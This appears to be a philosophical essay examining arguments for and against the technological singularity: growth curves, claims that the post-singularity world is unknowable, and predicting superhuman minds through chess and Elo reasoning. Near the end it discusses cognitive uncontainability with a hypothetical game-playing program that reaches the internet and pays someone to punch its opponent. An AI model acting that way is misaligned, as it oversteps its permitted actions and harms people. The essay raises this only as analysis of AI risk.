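The computer scientist Ed Felten, in Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, saw no theoretical basis for expecting a literal singularity, and wrote that virtually nothing in the natural or human world grows faster than exponentially over time. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied in the comments that human population did so for a very long time. Its growth rate rose from about 0.001% a year to 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%, so its doubling time fell from roughly 70,000 years to about 70. Christiano agreed that growth rates cannot rise for ever, but thought the real issue was whether there is still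 room for the economy to grow by 10% or 100% a year, since most people would call that a singularity.

Johansen and Sornette, in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, reached a similar view of the past. They found that population and economic output had both grown faster than exponentially for most of known history, on a path that would become infinite around 2052, give or take ten years. An earlier formula put the date for population in November 2026. They took the singular date as a sign of an abrupt change to a new pattern of growth, not as a forecast of infinite population, and noted that the population growth rate had already peaked in 1970, about eighty years earlier. They attributed this early slowdown to friction and to the finite size of the system. On their reading, the literal singularity is an artefact, as the trilemma says, but its date still indicates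 roughly when the old pattern has to end. It doesn't indicate what new pattern will follow, which for population was a slowdown.

### Exponentials and S-curves

Someone who gives up the infinity can use "singularity" as a metaphor for a time when technology transforms human life. The trilemma's author assumes that people who do this will rely on what is known as the Argument from Acceleration:

1. Technological progress has been accelerating for a long time.
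2. There are good reasons to think that it will go on accelerating for at least several more decades.
3. If it does, its achievements will be great enough to transform our bodies, minds, societies and economies.
4. So this transformation is likely.

The metaphorical horn is an objection to step 2. Growth that looks exponential may be the early part of a logistic curve (S-curve), which later levels off at a ceiling. In logistic growth, the rate is proportional both to the growth already achieved and to the growth still to come. With a starting rate of about 1 and a ceiling of 1,000, the equation is dx/dt = x(1 − x/1000). While x is small, the bracket is nearly 1 and growth is almost exponential. As x approaches 1,000, the bracket approaches zero, and so does the growth rate. The table compares an exponential curve with two logistic curves, whose ceilings are 1,000 and a million. All three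 start at 1.

| Time | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 | Logistic, ceiling 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.4 | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| 5 | 148 | 129 | 148 |
| 10 | about 22,000 | 957 | about 21,600 |
| 15 | about 3.3 million | 1,000 | about 766,000 |

Someone who had measurements only up to t = 2, with errors of a few per cent, could not tell which curve they came from. In other words, the data underdetermine the hypothesis. By t = 5 a careful observer could distinguish the lower S-curve from the exponential, but not the higher one. By t = 10 the exponential is 23 times as high as the lower S-curve but still within about 2% of the higher one.

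The physicist Theodore Modis argues in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012) that natural growth always follows a logistic curve, or S-curve, whether it involves rabbits in a fenced field, an epidemic, a rumour or the sales of a new product. In each case, early growth helps to produce more growth until the supply of grass, or of people who have not yet caught the disease or heard the rumour, begins to run out. His clearest historical example is the total oil produced in the United States. An exponential fits the record from 1859 to 1951 about as well as an S-curve, but after 1951 the exponential fits worse and worse while the S-curve continues to fit.

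Modis also rejects the "knee", the point where Kurzweil's curves seem to turn suddenly upwards, because an exponential has no such point. Moving one unit of time to the right multiplies every value by about 2.7, so the new stretch of curve is a copy of the old one with a different vertical scale. The apparent bend depends on how the graph is scaled. If the vertical axis goes up to 10,000 instead of 100, the bend moves 4.6 units to the right, and on a logarithmic axis the curve is a straight line. The web essay *The Singularity is Nonsense* objects to the name for the same reason, since no part of an exponential is more singular than any other, and Kevin Kelly's blog The Technium adds that such a curve will always seem to shoot up "just about now".

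This is a problem for anyone who dates the Singularity by the bend in a chart. It is less of a problem for someone who names a level that matters for another reason, such as the computing power needed to match a human brain. An exponential passes that level at a definite date, even though nothing special happens to the curve there.

### What early data say about the ceiling

Kurzweil accepts that no exponential lasts for ever. According to Modis, he argues that new technologies take over when old ones reach their limits, as transistors did from vacuum tubes, so that many small S-curves form a long exponential. He also argues that the final levelling-off does not matter because it will come only after the Singularity. Modis replies to the first argument that a chain of S-curves itself follows a larger S-curve, which also has a ceiling. This seems right in the very long run. Sandberg notes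 that even a civilisation spreading through space at the speed of light could reach a volume that grows only as the cube of time, which is slower than any exponential. He thinks it less clear that growth in knowledge or culture has to meet such a limit.

Kurzweil's other answer is harder to dismiss, because it depends on where the ceiling is. Modis tries to show that it is near. He suggests that an exponential and an S-curve become clearly different when the gap between them reaches 15%, which happens when the S-curve is at about 13% of its ceiling. So if a process is still following an exponential, at least a sevenfold increase remains. He then sets a maximum by arguing that a growth process that has completed less than 10% of its growth cannot have a serious effect on society, just as a seedling less than a tenth of the height of a full-grown tree is vulnerable to rabbits. Computing plainly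 does have a serious effect, so by this rule it must have passed 10% and cannot increase much more than tenfold. His examples suggest a factor of 14 at most, which he thinks is too small to be alarming.

The first half of this argument is sound. In the table, the exponential exceeds the S-curve by a fraction equal to (x − 1)/K, where x is the value of the exponential and K is the ceiling. If measurements accurate to 5% show no gap, K must be at least about 20 times the present level. The data therefore set a minimum for the ceiling but no maximum, because a ceiling a million times as high would produce an even smaller gap.

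The argument therefore depends on the 10% rule, and Modis's own figures for microchips count against it. He puts the number of transistors on a chip around 2012 at an eighth of its ceiling, after decades of doubling every two years. Eleven doublings earlier, in 1990, the number was about 1/16,000 of the ceiling. By his rule, microchips could not yet have had any serious effect on society, but they were already in offices, factories and telephone exchanges all over the world.

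His attempts to identify ceilings have had mixed success. An S-curve fitted to American AIDS deaths up to 1988 predicted that they would level off at 2.3% of all deaths, and figures for the following years matched the prediction. But he also thought that internet use in the United States had reached its ceiling at 72% of the population, and more than nine in ten Americans now use the internet. He would presumably answer that a new S-curve began, since he expected the world's internet use to grow further after a lull. That is a fair answer, but Kurzweil also argues that new S-curves begin in computing.

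Modis fits a curve to world population twice. Data from 1900 to 2009 give a curve that levels off below 10 billion. Data from the time of Christ to 2000, in intervals too long to show the recent slowdown, give a ceiling of 1.75 trillion in about the year 2700, with an uncertainty of 75% either way. The second ceiling is more than a hundred times the first, although the method is the same. Modis says the second figure is very uncertain because the data cover only the beginning of the curve.

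The better fit of an S-curve is also weak evidence, unless the margin is large. An exponential is a logistic curve with an infinitely high ceiling, so the best logistic curve can never fit worse than the best exponential. Modis finds that a logistic fits the growth of American GDP about three times as well by a standard measure of error, which is probably more than the extra flexibility can explain. He is also right that Kurzweil's preferred measure, a correlation close to 1, does not show that a curve has the right shape. But a slowdown in GDP is evidence only about GDP. Later data can distinguish the two curves, and Modis has tried to use such data by forecasting the dates of historical milestones, but nobody can tell from the early part of a curve how high it will go.

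This both supports and weakens the trilemma. The trilemma is right that a past exponential trend does not prove a future one. But it also relies on the claim that a natural law of logistic growth favours the rival hypothesis, and that exempting technology from this law would be special pleading. Even if such a law exists, it implies only that there is a ceiling, not where it is. In the table, a person who lives at level 1 and whose world changes completely at level 100 will see that change at nearly the same time on all three curves. The data may therefore fail to decide between an exponential and an S-curve even though both lead to the transformation in step 3. The metaphorical horn is a problem for the prediction only if the ceiling is below the level at which life is transformed.

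### Growth that only approaches the ideal

Chalmers distinguishes three senses of "singularity" and uses the moderate one, which he calls the "core" sense. In the loose sense, the word means rapid technological change with unpredictable results. In the very strict sense, it means that speed and intelligence go to infinity. In the core sense, it means an intelligence explosion through Good's mechanism, whether or not anything becomes infinite. Chalmers concedes that the speed explosion cannot run forever, but he says it might still push speed and intelligence far beyond the human level in a short time. The result would be "similar enough" to a true singularity for the name to be reasonable.

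The trilemma's author objects that Chalmers wants to use "singularity" both literally and metaphorically. If he means it literally, he must admit that nobody will ever observe one. If he means it metaphorically, he has to address the problem of the S-curves.

This answer fails, as an example from the same paper shows. A rough formula for water spiralling down a drain gives its speed as c/r, where r is the distance from the centre and c is a constant. At r = 0 the speed would be infinite, which is impossible, so the formula must fail somewhere near the centre. But it still implies that water one centimetre from the centre moves ten times as fast as water ten centimetres away. Someone who says this is applying a model where it works and expecting it to fail elsewhere. They are neither using a metaphor nor claiming that any water moves infinitely fast. Sandberg makes the same point about models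 of economic growth. A model that contains a singularity can describe the present or the near future accurately, even though it must break down before the singular date. He also warns that the name has led people to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical.

The trilemma's first premise therefore does not list every option. It would if every meaning that involves no infinity counted as metaphorical. Chalmers's core sense would then be metaphorical, but the objection to metaphorical senses would not cover it, because that objection applies only to predictions based on trend curves. Chalmers thinks hardware trends are a poor guide to when AI will arrive, since the main difficulty is finding the right software, and he bases his case for superintelligence on Good's argument. The trilemma's author allows that someone might defend the metaphorical sense with a different argument, but finds it hard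 to imagine one as influential as the Argument from Acceleration. Good's argument is surely a candidate, and it is older than most of the trend curves.

The objection does leave Chalmers with something to prove, because we can know that a model breaks down before the singular date without knowing how long before. The idea of a speed explosion is useful only if we know roughly how far the machines would get before something stopped them, just as the formula for the drain is useful only if we know roughly how near the centre it holds. Chalmers says that human processing is unlikely to be "even close to the limits of what is physically possible", which is very plausible for speed and memory. Sandberg cites a physical bound that would allow a one-kilogram object a metre across to store about 10⁴³ bits.

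Intelligence is different, because a machine with vast speed and memory might still meet problems that get harder as fast as it improves. Walsh saw no reason to believe either that human intelligence is close to the limit or that the limit is far above it, though he expected machines to pass the human level within 30 or 40 years. If the best possible designer of machines were only twice as good as the best human one, Good's loop would begin and then stop almost at once. If it were a thousand times as good, growth could follow an S-curve throughout and still be as great a break in history as anything Vinge described.

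## Whether something can be unimaginable in detail and understood in essence

A break in history as great as the one Vinge described could happen without anything becoming infinite. But the people who predict it still have to explain how they know so much about it. Brand, in *Non-Singularity scenarios*, summarises a talk in which Vinge predicted a transformation so profound that "the other side of it is unknowable". In the next sentence, Brand reports that artificial intelligences will drive it by learning to educate themselves and then passing human capacity "with shocking suddenness". A writer for the Lifeboat Foundation mocks this combination by calling the Singularity "a prediction about the point where prediction breaks".

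Calling the Singularity unimaginable in detail but understood in essence need not be contradictory, because people can sensibly predict that their predictions will fail. Weather forecasters know that a forecast for a particular day more than about two weeks ahead will be little better than the seasonal average, and they know why. So it matters what is supposed to fail at the Singularity, and whether the defenders' own claims depend on it.

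### Four claims that one word covers

Vinge and others who describe the Singularity say in different ways that we can't know or imagine what follows it. The phrase "completely unknowable" comes from his interview with Kelly (1995), in *Singular Visionary*. Vinge told another interviewer, Jayme Lynn Blaschke, that the world after the Singularity is "intrinsically unknowable to people on our side". A writer for *Reason* magazine said his stories were about a future that "may be impossible for us even to imagine", and More, in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, takes him to mean that "we cannot conceive of life" after that point. David Wood, who defends the idea on Transpolitica's website, calls the outcomes "practically impossible to foresee". These expressions make at least four different claims, and each can be true when others are false.

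One sense of "unimaginable" is that we cannot picture the thing. René Descartes's example was a polygon with a thousand sides. Nobody can picture it as distinct from a circle, but anyone who knows some geometry can work out that its angles add up to 998 × 180 = 179,640 degrees. People understand this shape completely although they cannot picture it.

Calling something unimaginable can also mean that we cannot predict it. Students cannot predict the questions in tomorrow's exam, but they can picture the exam paper and will understand the questions when they read them.

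We might also be unable to understand the world after the Singularity even if somebody explained it to us. A dog can learn to predict when its owner will come home from work, but no explanation would give it the idea of a salary. Vinge contrasts cases like this with Mark Twain, who could not have predicted the twenty-first century but would understand it within a day or two if a time machine brought him here.

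The last claim is that nobody could know a detail beforehand, whatever evidence they collected. This isn't true of the exam questions, because the examiner already knows them. An example that fits is the moment when a particular radioactive atom will decay, since according to standard quantum mechanics nothing earlier determines it. Bostrom's Unpredictability, taken literally, is a claim of this kind. He pointed out that it implies not only that we don't now know what the world will be like after the Singularity, but also that "such knowledge cannot be had".

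Damien Sullivan had separated some of these claims in an email of July 1998, before Hanson's discussion began. People in 1798 could not predict 1898, he wrote, and science-fiction writers expect to be wrong. Sullivan thought Vinge was worried about something else, "being unable to imagine possibilities at all", but did not share the worry. He expected that people who imagined enough futures might well get close to the real one, without knowing beforehand which it was, and that whatever happened would very likely be explainable to us. Sullivan therefore accepted that the future is unpredictable but denied that it is unimaginable or incomprehensible, a position that cannot be stated if "unknowable" is used for all three.

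### The contradiction argument

The critics' complaint about defenders like Vinge can take the form of an argument with three premises:

1. The Singularity is by definition an event beyond which nobody can know anything.
2. The people who predict it claim to know its cause, its scale and its value, meaning whether it will be good or bad.
3. Any good grounds for these claims would be knowledge of what lies beyond the event.
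4. So if the defenders have good grounds, their definition does not fit the event they predict. If they have none, they should stop making the claims.

Premise 1 is true of only some defenders. Wood includes unforeseeable outcomes in his definition, and Vinge told Kelly that unknowability was the reason for the name. But Kurzweil never accepted literal unknowability, and a defender can follow Bostrom in leaving it out of the definition and treating it as a probable result of creating superhuman minds. Defenders who do this and also claim to know the scale and value of the result may still contradict themselves, but they can resolve the contradiction by dropping one of the two beliefs, without giving up the concept itself.

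Premise 2 also fits some defenders better than others. Vinge claims to know the cause of the Singularity and something about its scale, but he is much more careful about whether the change will be good. In his reply to the commentators, he regretted that his version of the Singularity "does not preclude side-effects such as the destruction of humanity". Kurzweil is far more confident that the change will be good.

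Premise 3 is largely false when applied to the Singularity's cause. A person who lights the fuse of an unlabelled firework knows what will set it off without knowing what it will look like. The creation of superhuman minds likewise comes before the Singularity, so people can study how it might happen. But they need some knowledge of what follows to say that it will produce a break with the past rather than come to little, and a good deal more to say that the break will be welcome.

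Whether there is a contradiction also depends on which of the four claims is meant by "nobody can know anything". If it means only that nobody can picture the later world, people may still have grounds for beliefs about it, just as they can understand a thousand-sided polygon without being able to picture it.

If "unimaginable" means that nobody can predict the later world, whether that world can still be understood in essence depends on how much of it is unpredictable. Wood answers the charge of contradiction with an analogy. If a terrorist wires a nuclear bomb to a trigger that depends on radioactive decay, nobody can predict when the bomb will go off, but everyone can predict that the result will be devastating. He also cites the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who wrote in 1873 about a rock balanced on a mountainside, where a push too small to measure determines which valley it falls into.

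These examples show that a person can know how large an event will be without knowing its details, but not that anyone knows how large the Singularity would be. We know what the bomb will do because people have exploded nuclear bombs and measured the effects, and only the time is unknown. Maxwell's observer can walk down and look at both valleys. Nobody has inspected a world run by superhuman minds, so Wood needs other evidence for its scale. Maxwell's case also shows that knowing an event's scale is different from knowing its value. The observer knows that the rock will fall a long way, but if only one valley has a village, they don't know whether anybody will be hurt.

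If we could not understand the world after the Singularity even with help, we might still know useful things about it. Most people who take aspirin can't explain how it works, but they know it relieves headaches because so many people have tried it. This kind of knowledge requires a record of results or an expert we have reason to trust, and there is no such record for the world after the Singularity.

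The contradiction is real if nobody can know anything about that world beforehand, not even that it will differ greatly from ours. A defender who holds this view can still name a cause, but can hardly call it the cause of a great change. Saying only that nobody can predict, understand or know everything about the later world avoids the contradiction and leaves room for claims about cause, scale and value. The defender can then no longer use unknowability as an excuse, and has to say which things people can know and give reasons for each.

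### Whether ignorance leaves any reason to act

Bostrom argued that the strict wording, if we were convinced of it, would leave us no reason to try to make the Singularity happen in a desirable way. If nobody could foresee anything beyond it, we could not anticipate how our present actions would affect the world afterwards.

This argument depends on our knowing something about how present choices change the odds of a good outcome. Suppose the future will turn out either well, which we value at 100, or badly, which we value at −100. If the chance of a good outcome is 40% whatever we do, every option has an expected value of 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100 = −20, and it makes no difference which we choose. If one option raises the chance to 41%, its expected value is −18, which is a reason to prefer it. We can steer in this way without knowing which outcome will happen or what daily life will be like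 in either case.

Bostrom's argument does not prove that the strict claim is false, since we might have no reason to steer. But few people who talk about the Singularity accept that. Wood calls its outcomes practically impossible to foresee, but he also writes, about managing the technologies that lead to it, "We have no time to lose". He could say that the aim is to prevent a leap into the unknown, which someone happy enough with the present could coherently want. But that person would still have to believe that some of the possible outcomes are worse than the present. Wood also wants people to manage the change, which requires the knowledge that Bostrom describes.

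Vinge took this argument seriously. In his reply he wrote that if the transition is gradual, it is "a matter of life and death" to speculate about what superhumans might be like. *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024) includes a 2008 interview in which Vinge says that human actions will affect the outcome, especially if the transition takes years. He says he hesitates to talk about planning, because people cannot "visualize the web of cause and effect that determines what is dangerous when". He recommends relying on the internet to bring in as many people's knowledge as possible. This is a reasonable response to partial ignorance, but it would not help if nobody knew anything.

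### Speculation and the will of God

Hanson quoted Vinge's admission that he liked "to think about what things would be like afterwards", and concluded that Vinge "clearly does not really believe" that such things are unknowable. In Hanson's view, there is no sharp horizon, and our vision fades into a fog of possibilities.

A person can speculate about something without claiming to know it, so it is too quick to charge Vinge with inconsistency. Mitchell Porter, one of the commentators, made the point near the end of the email discussion by joking that he had discovered what will actually happen at the Singularity by listing possibilities and flipping a coin. If every flip happened to be right, Porter would have described the future correctly without knowing anything about it. Vinge's speculations would contradict only the claim that the later world is unimaginable. Vinge also warned at the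 start of his reply that his conjectures and scenarios were "not consistent" with one another, which he regarded as natural for scenarios, so he was plainly not asserting all of them.

Hanson's case is stronger where Vinge relies on his guesses. In the interview with Kelly, Vinge suggests that the Singularity may explain Fermi's paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other intelligent life. Other civilisations may have become "so weird there's no way to interact with them". This explains why we see no sign of them only if we have some idea how such civilisations behave, because one we knew nothing about would be as likely to be visible to us as not. Vinge cannot hold that what lies beyond the Singularity is completely unknowable and also use it to explain an observation.

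Hanson challenged Vinge's claim that superhuman minds are unknowable, contending that a creature with human-level cognition could understand higher levels in at least some general way. Vinge admitted that he did not have "any killer argument" against this. He instead gave some reasons for his intuition, including that higher technologies might make possible styles of cognition "radically different from ours", as Hanson later quoted him. He then noticed that several of these reasons depended on assumptions about what superhuman minds would be like, particularly on analogies with networks of computers, and added "Sorry!" The strict claim is hard to support because anyone arguing that nobody can understand such minds has to say something about them. The same assumptions can support the milder claim, that we would understand them less well, without contradiction.

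Damien Broderick quoted Sandberg as complaining that many discussions of the Singularity just close with the words "But we cannot predict anything about the post singularity world!" Sandberg compared this to the way religious believers end an inquiry by saying that something is the will of God. His main target was the version of the Singularity he called the Transcension, in which people change into something completely different. He thought it the most dangerous version because people who find it overwhelming come to regard it as destiny and feel helpless. Hanson repeated the comparison and asked Vinge to rebuke the fans who scolded others for trying to analyse what comes after the Singularity.

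A claim can end an inquiry and still be true. For two thousand years people tried to divide any given angle into three equal parts using only a straightedge and compass. In 1837 Pierre Wantzel proved that this is impossible, and mathematicians were right to stop looking for a method. Vinge had only an intuition about the Singularity, as he acknowledged, and an intuition is far too little to justify telling other people to stop thinking about the subject. He did not tell them to stop, and he went on thinking about it himself.

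### Nielsen's three hypotheses

Michael Nielsen took "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable", and observed that few predictions are certain. Before the American presidential election of 1996, nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the available evidence justified giving Clinton a very high probability of winning. On this account, an event is predictable to some degree whenever we have grounds for giving different probabilities to different outcomes. Ruling out some outcomes is enough, even if the remaining ones are equally likely. If a law of physics rules out four of ten equally likely outcomes, the probability of each of the others rises from 10% to about 17%.

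Nielsen then divided Vinge's conception into three hypotheses, all of which he thought it needed:

- The Dominant AI hypothesis: within a few decades, machines will come to dominate all the areas of life in which human superiority has been important.
- The Incomprehensibility hypothesis: if that happens, we will not be able to make predictions beyond that point.
- The Defeatist hypothesis: new technologies will make possible anything that the laws of physics allow, so it is pointless to try to make predictions.

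He found the Dominant AI hypothesis highly questionable, because very intelligent beings might be unwilling or unable to dominate everything. His example was the physicist Richard Feynman, who never ran for president. He thought the other two hypotheses far too pessimistic. Even if the Defeatist hypothesis is right that everything physically possible will happen, there is still a great deal of work to do to find out what is physically possible. In 1982, for instance, physicists proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only facts available since the 1920s.

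The division is useful because each hypothesis needs its own evidence. A person could expect machines to dominate everything and still think we can predict a good deal about what they will do. The division also drew attention to a prediction Vinge had made himself. He recalled suggesting that after the Singularity, any goal that humans can state, and whose success they can measure, might be attainable. He now granted that Nielsen had given good examples of clear goals that would remain unattainable.

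The Incomprehensibility hypothesis is misnamed, however, because as Nielsen states it, it concerns prediction. He warns elsewhere in the same comment that understanding something does not necessarily mean being able to predict it. Historians, for example, understand the causes of many wars that nobody predicted. So an argument that we can make some predictions about superhuman machines does not settle whether we could understand them, which was the subject of Vinge's milder claim.

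The election example also has a problem, because everybody knew beforehand that the winner would almost certainly be Clinton or Dole and had only to divide the probability between them. Sullivan had described Vinge's wall as a place where people cannot even list the possibilities. If so, a careful forecaster has to add an entry for "something nobody has thought of", which might deserve most of the probability. Assigning equal probabilities does not help, because the results depend on how one draws up the list. Listing "humans survive" and "humans do not survive" gives survival one chance in two, but splitting survival into "as rulers", "as equals" and "as pets" raises it to three chances in four without any new evidence.

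Nielsen's standard is also very easy to meet. A forecaster who gives one outcome 51% and the other 49% has made a prediction by this standard, but not a very useful one. Nielsen knew that the constraints he could derive from physics and computer science were arguably not the interesting ones, and he was not sure that people could say much about how social, political and economic institutions would develop. So he refutes the claim that nothing is predictable, but leaves open the possibility that the things people most want to know are almost unpredictable.

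### Knowing something by description

The best defence of Vinge starts from the fact that people often know that something of a certain kind exists without knowing which thing it is. The philosopher Bertrand Russell distinguished knowledge by acquaintance, which comes from direct awareness of a thing, from knowledge by description, which is knowing only that something fits a phrase such as "the so-and-so". In one of his examples, people know that the candidate who gets the most votes will win, but not which candidate that is.

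In the same way, we can talk about the tallest person alive in 2100 without knowing who it will be. The person may not have been born yet, but the phrase is clear, and we can already draw conclusions from it. By definition, that person will be at least as tall as anyone else alive then. Given what we know about human height, they will very probably be more than two metres tall.

The Institute for Advanced Study explains that physicists similarly use "singularity" as shorthand for the still unknown core of a black hole, which they expect a better theory to describe without any singularity. They can name the core by its place in a theory they know is incomplete. A defender of Vinge can say that "the Singularity" likewise names whatever change superhuman minds would bring about, and that the name makes sense even if we know almost nothing else about the change.

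We can sometimes be certain of a general fact about things without knowing their details. In any group of 367 people, at least two share a birthday, because there are only 366 possible dates. This reasoning uses only the number of people and the number of dates, so we don't need to know anything about the individuals. Good's argument similarly relies on the process by which machines improve machines, without describing the machines that result. If its premises are true, our ignorance of those machines is no objection to it. This is enough to defeat the general complaint that nobody can know the essence of a thing without knowing its details.

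The defence has limits, though, because a clear description may fit nothing. "The largest prime number" is as clear as "the tallest person alive in 2100", but there is no such number, since there are infinitely many primes. We can be almost certain that somebody will be the tallest person alive in 2100, and astronomers have strong evidence that black holes exist. But it is disputed whether superhuman minds will cause a break in history, and being able to describe such a break does not help to settle the dispute. The same description may also fit several different futures, as Bostrom's three claims show.

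Most of what we can say about the tallest person in 2100 comes from measurements of billions of people. The nearest comparison for the effects of a far more intelligent kind of mind is a single case, the rise of humans among the other animals, and Vinge relies on it heavily. One case can show that something is possible and suggest what to look for, but it is a poor guide to what usually happens.

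A defender may add that the ignorance will not last. The roboticist Hans Moravec told Vinge in 1982 that he agreed with everything except the word "singularity", because the transition would seem smooth and intelligible to those taking part. Vinge told Orban that Moravec had said, "I intend to ride that curve". Vinge conceded that his claims about unintelligibility might become a "moot point" if people became smarter on the way. This concession fits his remark to Blaschke, which was only about people living before the Singularity. But it doesn't help us assess what defenders say today, because they are also living before the Singularity.

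### Hope, fear and a date

Knowing only that the Singularity would be a great change caused by superhuman minds is not enough to decide whether to welcome it. In his 1998 comment for Hanson's discussion, Yudkowsky wrote "I can't model the Singularity" and refused to say what life would be like afterwards, but he still said it would be a good thing. He reasoned that superintelligent beings would be better than we are at working out what is truly good, more likely to be motivated by it, and better equipped to bring it about.

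This argument is an attempt to judge the value of an outcome without knowing the outcome. It has the right form, since people trust a good doctor to choose a treatment that they could not choose themselves. But it depends entirely on the claim that greater intelligence brings better aims, which is a substantial claim about the minds in question. Yudkowsky recognised part of the risk. His argument assumed that moral questions have true answers, and he wrote that he could be "suicidally wrong" if they do not. In the same discussion, Bostrom denied that a sufficiently intelligent being would adopt worthy goals of its own accord. Yudkowsky later gave up his early view and became one of the best-known people to warn that superintelligent machines could kill everyone. His hope and his later fear both depended on what he believed about how a superior mind's intelligence is related to its goals,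 not on the idea of a superior mind alone.

Vinge discussed the fear in a short 1996 essay attached to his reply. He wrote that many people are frightened because they think of how humans treat animals. He preferred to compare the world after the Singularity with bacteria, which exchange genetic material so freely that losers as well as winners contribute to later solutions, and with companies, which can merge and split without many people dying. He concluded that it "need not be a cruel world". His comparisons may be no better than the one he rejects, but they show how much the fear depends on which analogy people choose.

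Ignorance is probably a slightly better reason for fear than for hope. Human life depends on a fairly narrow range of temperatures, foods and institutions, so a very large change made without regard for them would be more likely to do harm than good, just as random edits usually break a working computer program. But this reasoning assumes that the change will take no account of us, and minds that care about people would not make random edits. It therefore justifies caution in someone who has no idea what the minds making the change would want, but it matters much less once we have evidence about their aims, whether that evidence is reassuring or alarming.

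A date is different, because it concerns what happens before the Singularity. Doctors can say roughly when a baby will be born without knowing anything about the life it will lead. In the same way, a defender can predict when the Singularity will begin and still consistently say that the world after it is unknowable. But doctors can rely on millions of earlier births. The description of the Singularity contains no date, so the evidence for one has to come from trends in computing and judgements about how much work remains. Wood thinks this evidence is too weak to support any firm date. He points out that software does not improve along a smooth curve, and that a single breakthrough, such as the one in neural networks around 2012, can set off much wider progress than anyone expected.

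## What can be predicted about minds smarter than ours

Predicting the world after the Singularity depends largely on predicting the superhuman minds in it. The strong Event Horizon claim, as Yudkowsky summarised it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is that we can say nothing about them. The argument uses an example from chess. Anyone who could foresee every move of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could make those moves themselves and play as well as Deep Blue. So a weaker player cannot foresee them. On this view, a mind that surpasses us at everything would be equally unpredictable in everything, and so would any future it shaped.

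The argument is nearly right about moves. A beginner can predict a champion's move when only one is legal, and anyone who has learnt the simple strategy for noughts and crosses plays it as well as any possible opponent. But in a game complex enough for one player to be much better than another, the weaker player usually can't predict what the stronger one will do next. The argument's next step is wrong, because people can often predict where a series of moves will lead without predicting the moves.

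### Foreseeing the win but not the moves

Yudkowsky does not accept the strong claim himself. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), he imagines watching Kasparov play an ordinary grandmaster, Mr. G. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves. He can only guess that either player will make the best move he himself can find, so he makes the same guess for both. But because he believes Kasparov is the better player, he can still predict that the game will end in one of the vast number of positions in which Kasparov has won. A draw or a loss for Kasparov would count against that belief.

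Chess players put numbers on such predictions. The Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, gives each player a rating that reflects past results. If one player's rating is D points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. For equal players D is 0, and E is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. With an advantage of 400 points, E is 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91, and with 800 points it is 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99. Over a hundred games, the weaker player should expect about nine points in the first case and one in the second. The formula predicts points, not wins, so a score of 0.91 could come from 91 wins and nine losses or from 82 wins and 18 draws. But it contains no moves at all, and someone who has never learnt how a knight moves can use it.

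Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on a reference site about AI safety, names this state of mind after Vinge. As a program gets better at something, an observer becomes less sure of its exact actions and surer of their outcome. The article illustrates this with an imaginary chess opponent called RandomBlue. Suppose that on every turn you give a probability to each of Deep Blue's possible moves, and RandomBlue picks its move at random using those probabilities. If you have no idea which of 20 legal moves Deep Blue will make, you might give each one 5%, and RandomBlue would be equally likely to make any of them. Your forecast for the next move is the same for both opponents, but you should expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, the move is probably better than you realized, whereas an unlikely move from RandomBlue is probably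 a blunder.

We can know more about an agent than a forecast of its actions contains. For example, we know that Deep Blue selects its moves because of where they lead. One reader of *Belief in Intelligence* objected that a pinball also takes an unpredictable path to a predictable end. But if somebody blocks the hole, the ball comes to rest somewhere else, whereas a driver who finds a road closed takes another route to the same place. Another reader compared Kasparov to a thermostat set to 20°C. We can predict the temperature of the room, but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are inside.

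### Where chess is a poor guide

Yudkowsky can predict that Kasparov will win because he knows what Kasparov wants, what moves the rules allow, and what counts as a win. He also knows from a long record of games that Kasparov is good at winning. We might know none of this about a superhuman machine.

To predict a result from a player's skill, we also need to know the player's goal. Suppose we think it as likely as not that an 800-point favourite has taken a bribe to lose. An honest favourite has an expected score of 0.99, while a bribed one can simply resign and score 0. Our forecast is therefore 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.495, almost exactly what we would expect from two equal players. The favourite's skill makes the result nearly certain in either case, but it doesn't help us predict which result we will see. Similarly, greater intelligence makes a machine more likely to achieve its goal,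 without making us any surer what that goal is.

Arbital's partial answer is that we may know more about an agent's methods than about its goals. If we found a huge alien machine full of superconducting cables, we could guess that the cables carried electricity efficiently and that something intelligent had designed them, without knowing what the electricity was for. Almost any large project needs energy, so we can expect a powerful mind to gather it. We can also try to infer an agent's goal from what its past actions have in common, but many goals can explain the same actions. A player who has won every tournament that offered a prize may want to win or may want money, and we can't tell which until someone offers the player money to lose.

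A smarter mind may also not be limited to the rules we know. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent uncontainable when we cannot hold all its possible strategies in our minds. A chess program is uncontainable for a novice within the game, but the novice knows that it won't knock the board over. Outside a game there is no such guarantee. Yudkowsky imagines a program that plays noughts and crosses, where a human can always force a draw. If the program could turn its own circuits into a radio, get onto the internet and pay a bystander to punch its opponent, it would have many more possible moves than it appeared to have.

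He also describes a harder case, in which we would not recognise a successful strategy even if we saw it. People in the eleventh century could understand cooling a house with water from a nearby river, but they lacked the physics to see why an air conditioner should work, even if someone showed them a drawing of one. They could still predict that a visitor from our time who wanted to cool a house, and knew how, would succeed.

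However, that prediction leaves out side effects. For decades, air conditioners contained gases that damage the ozone layer, and nobody could have foreseen this just from knowing that people wanted cool rooms. Someone who can predict the result of a chess game knows nearly everything of interest, because only the result matters, but outside chess, bystanders often care more about the side effects than about whether the agent got what it wanted. Those side effects depend on the agent's particular actions, which we can't foresee.

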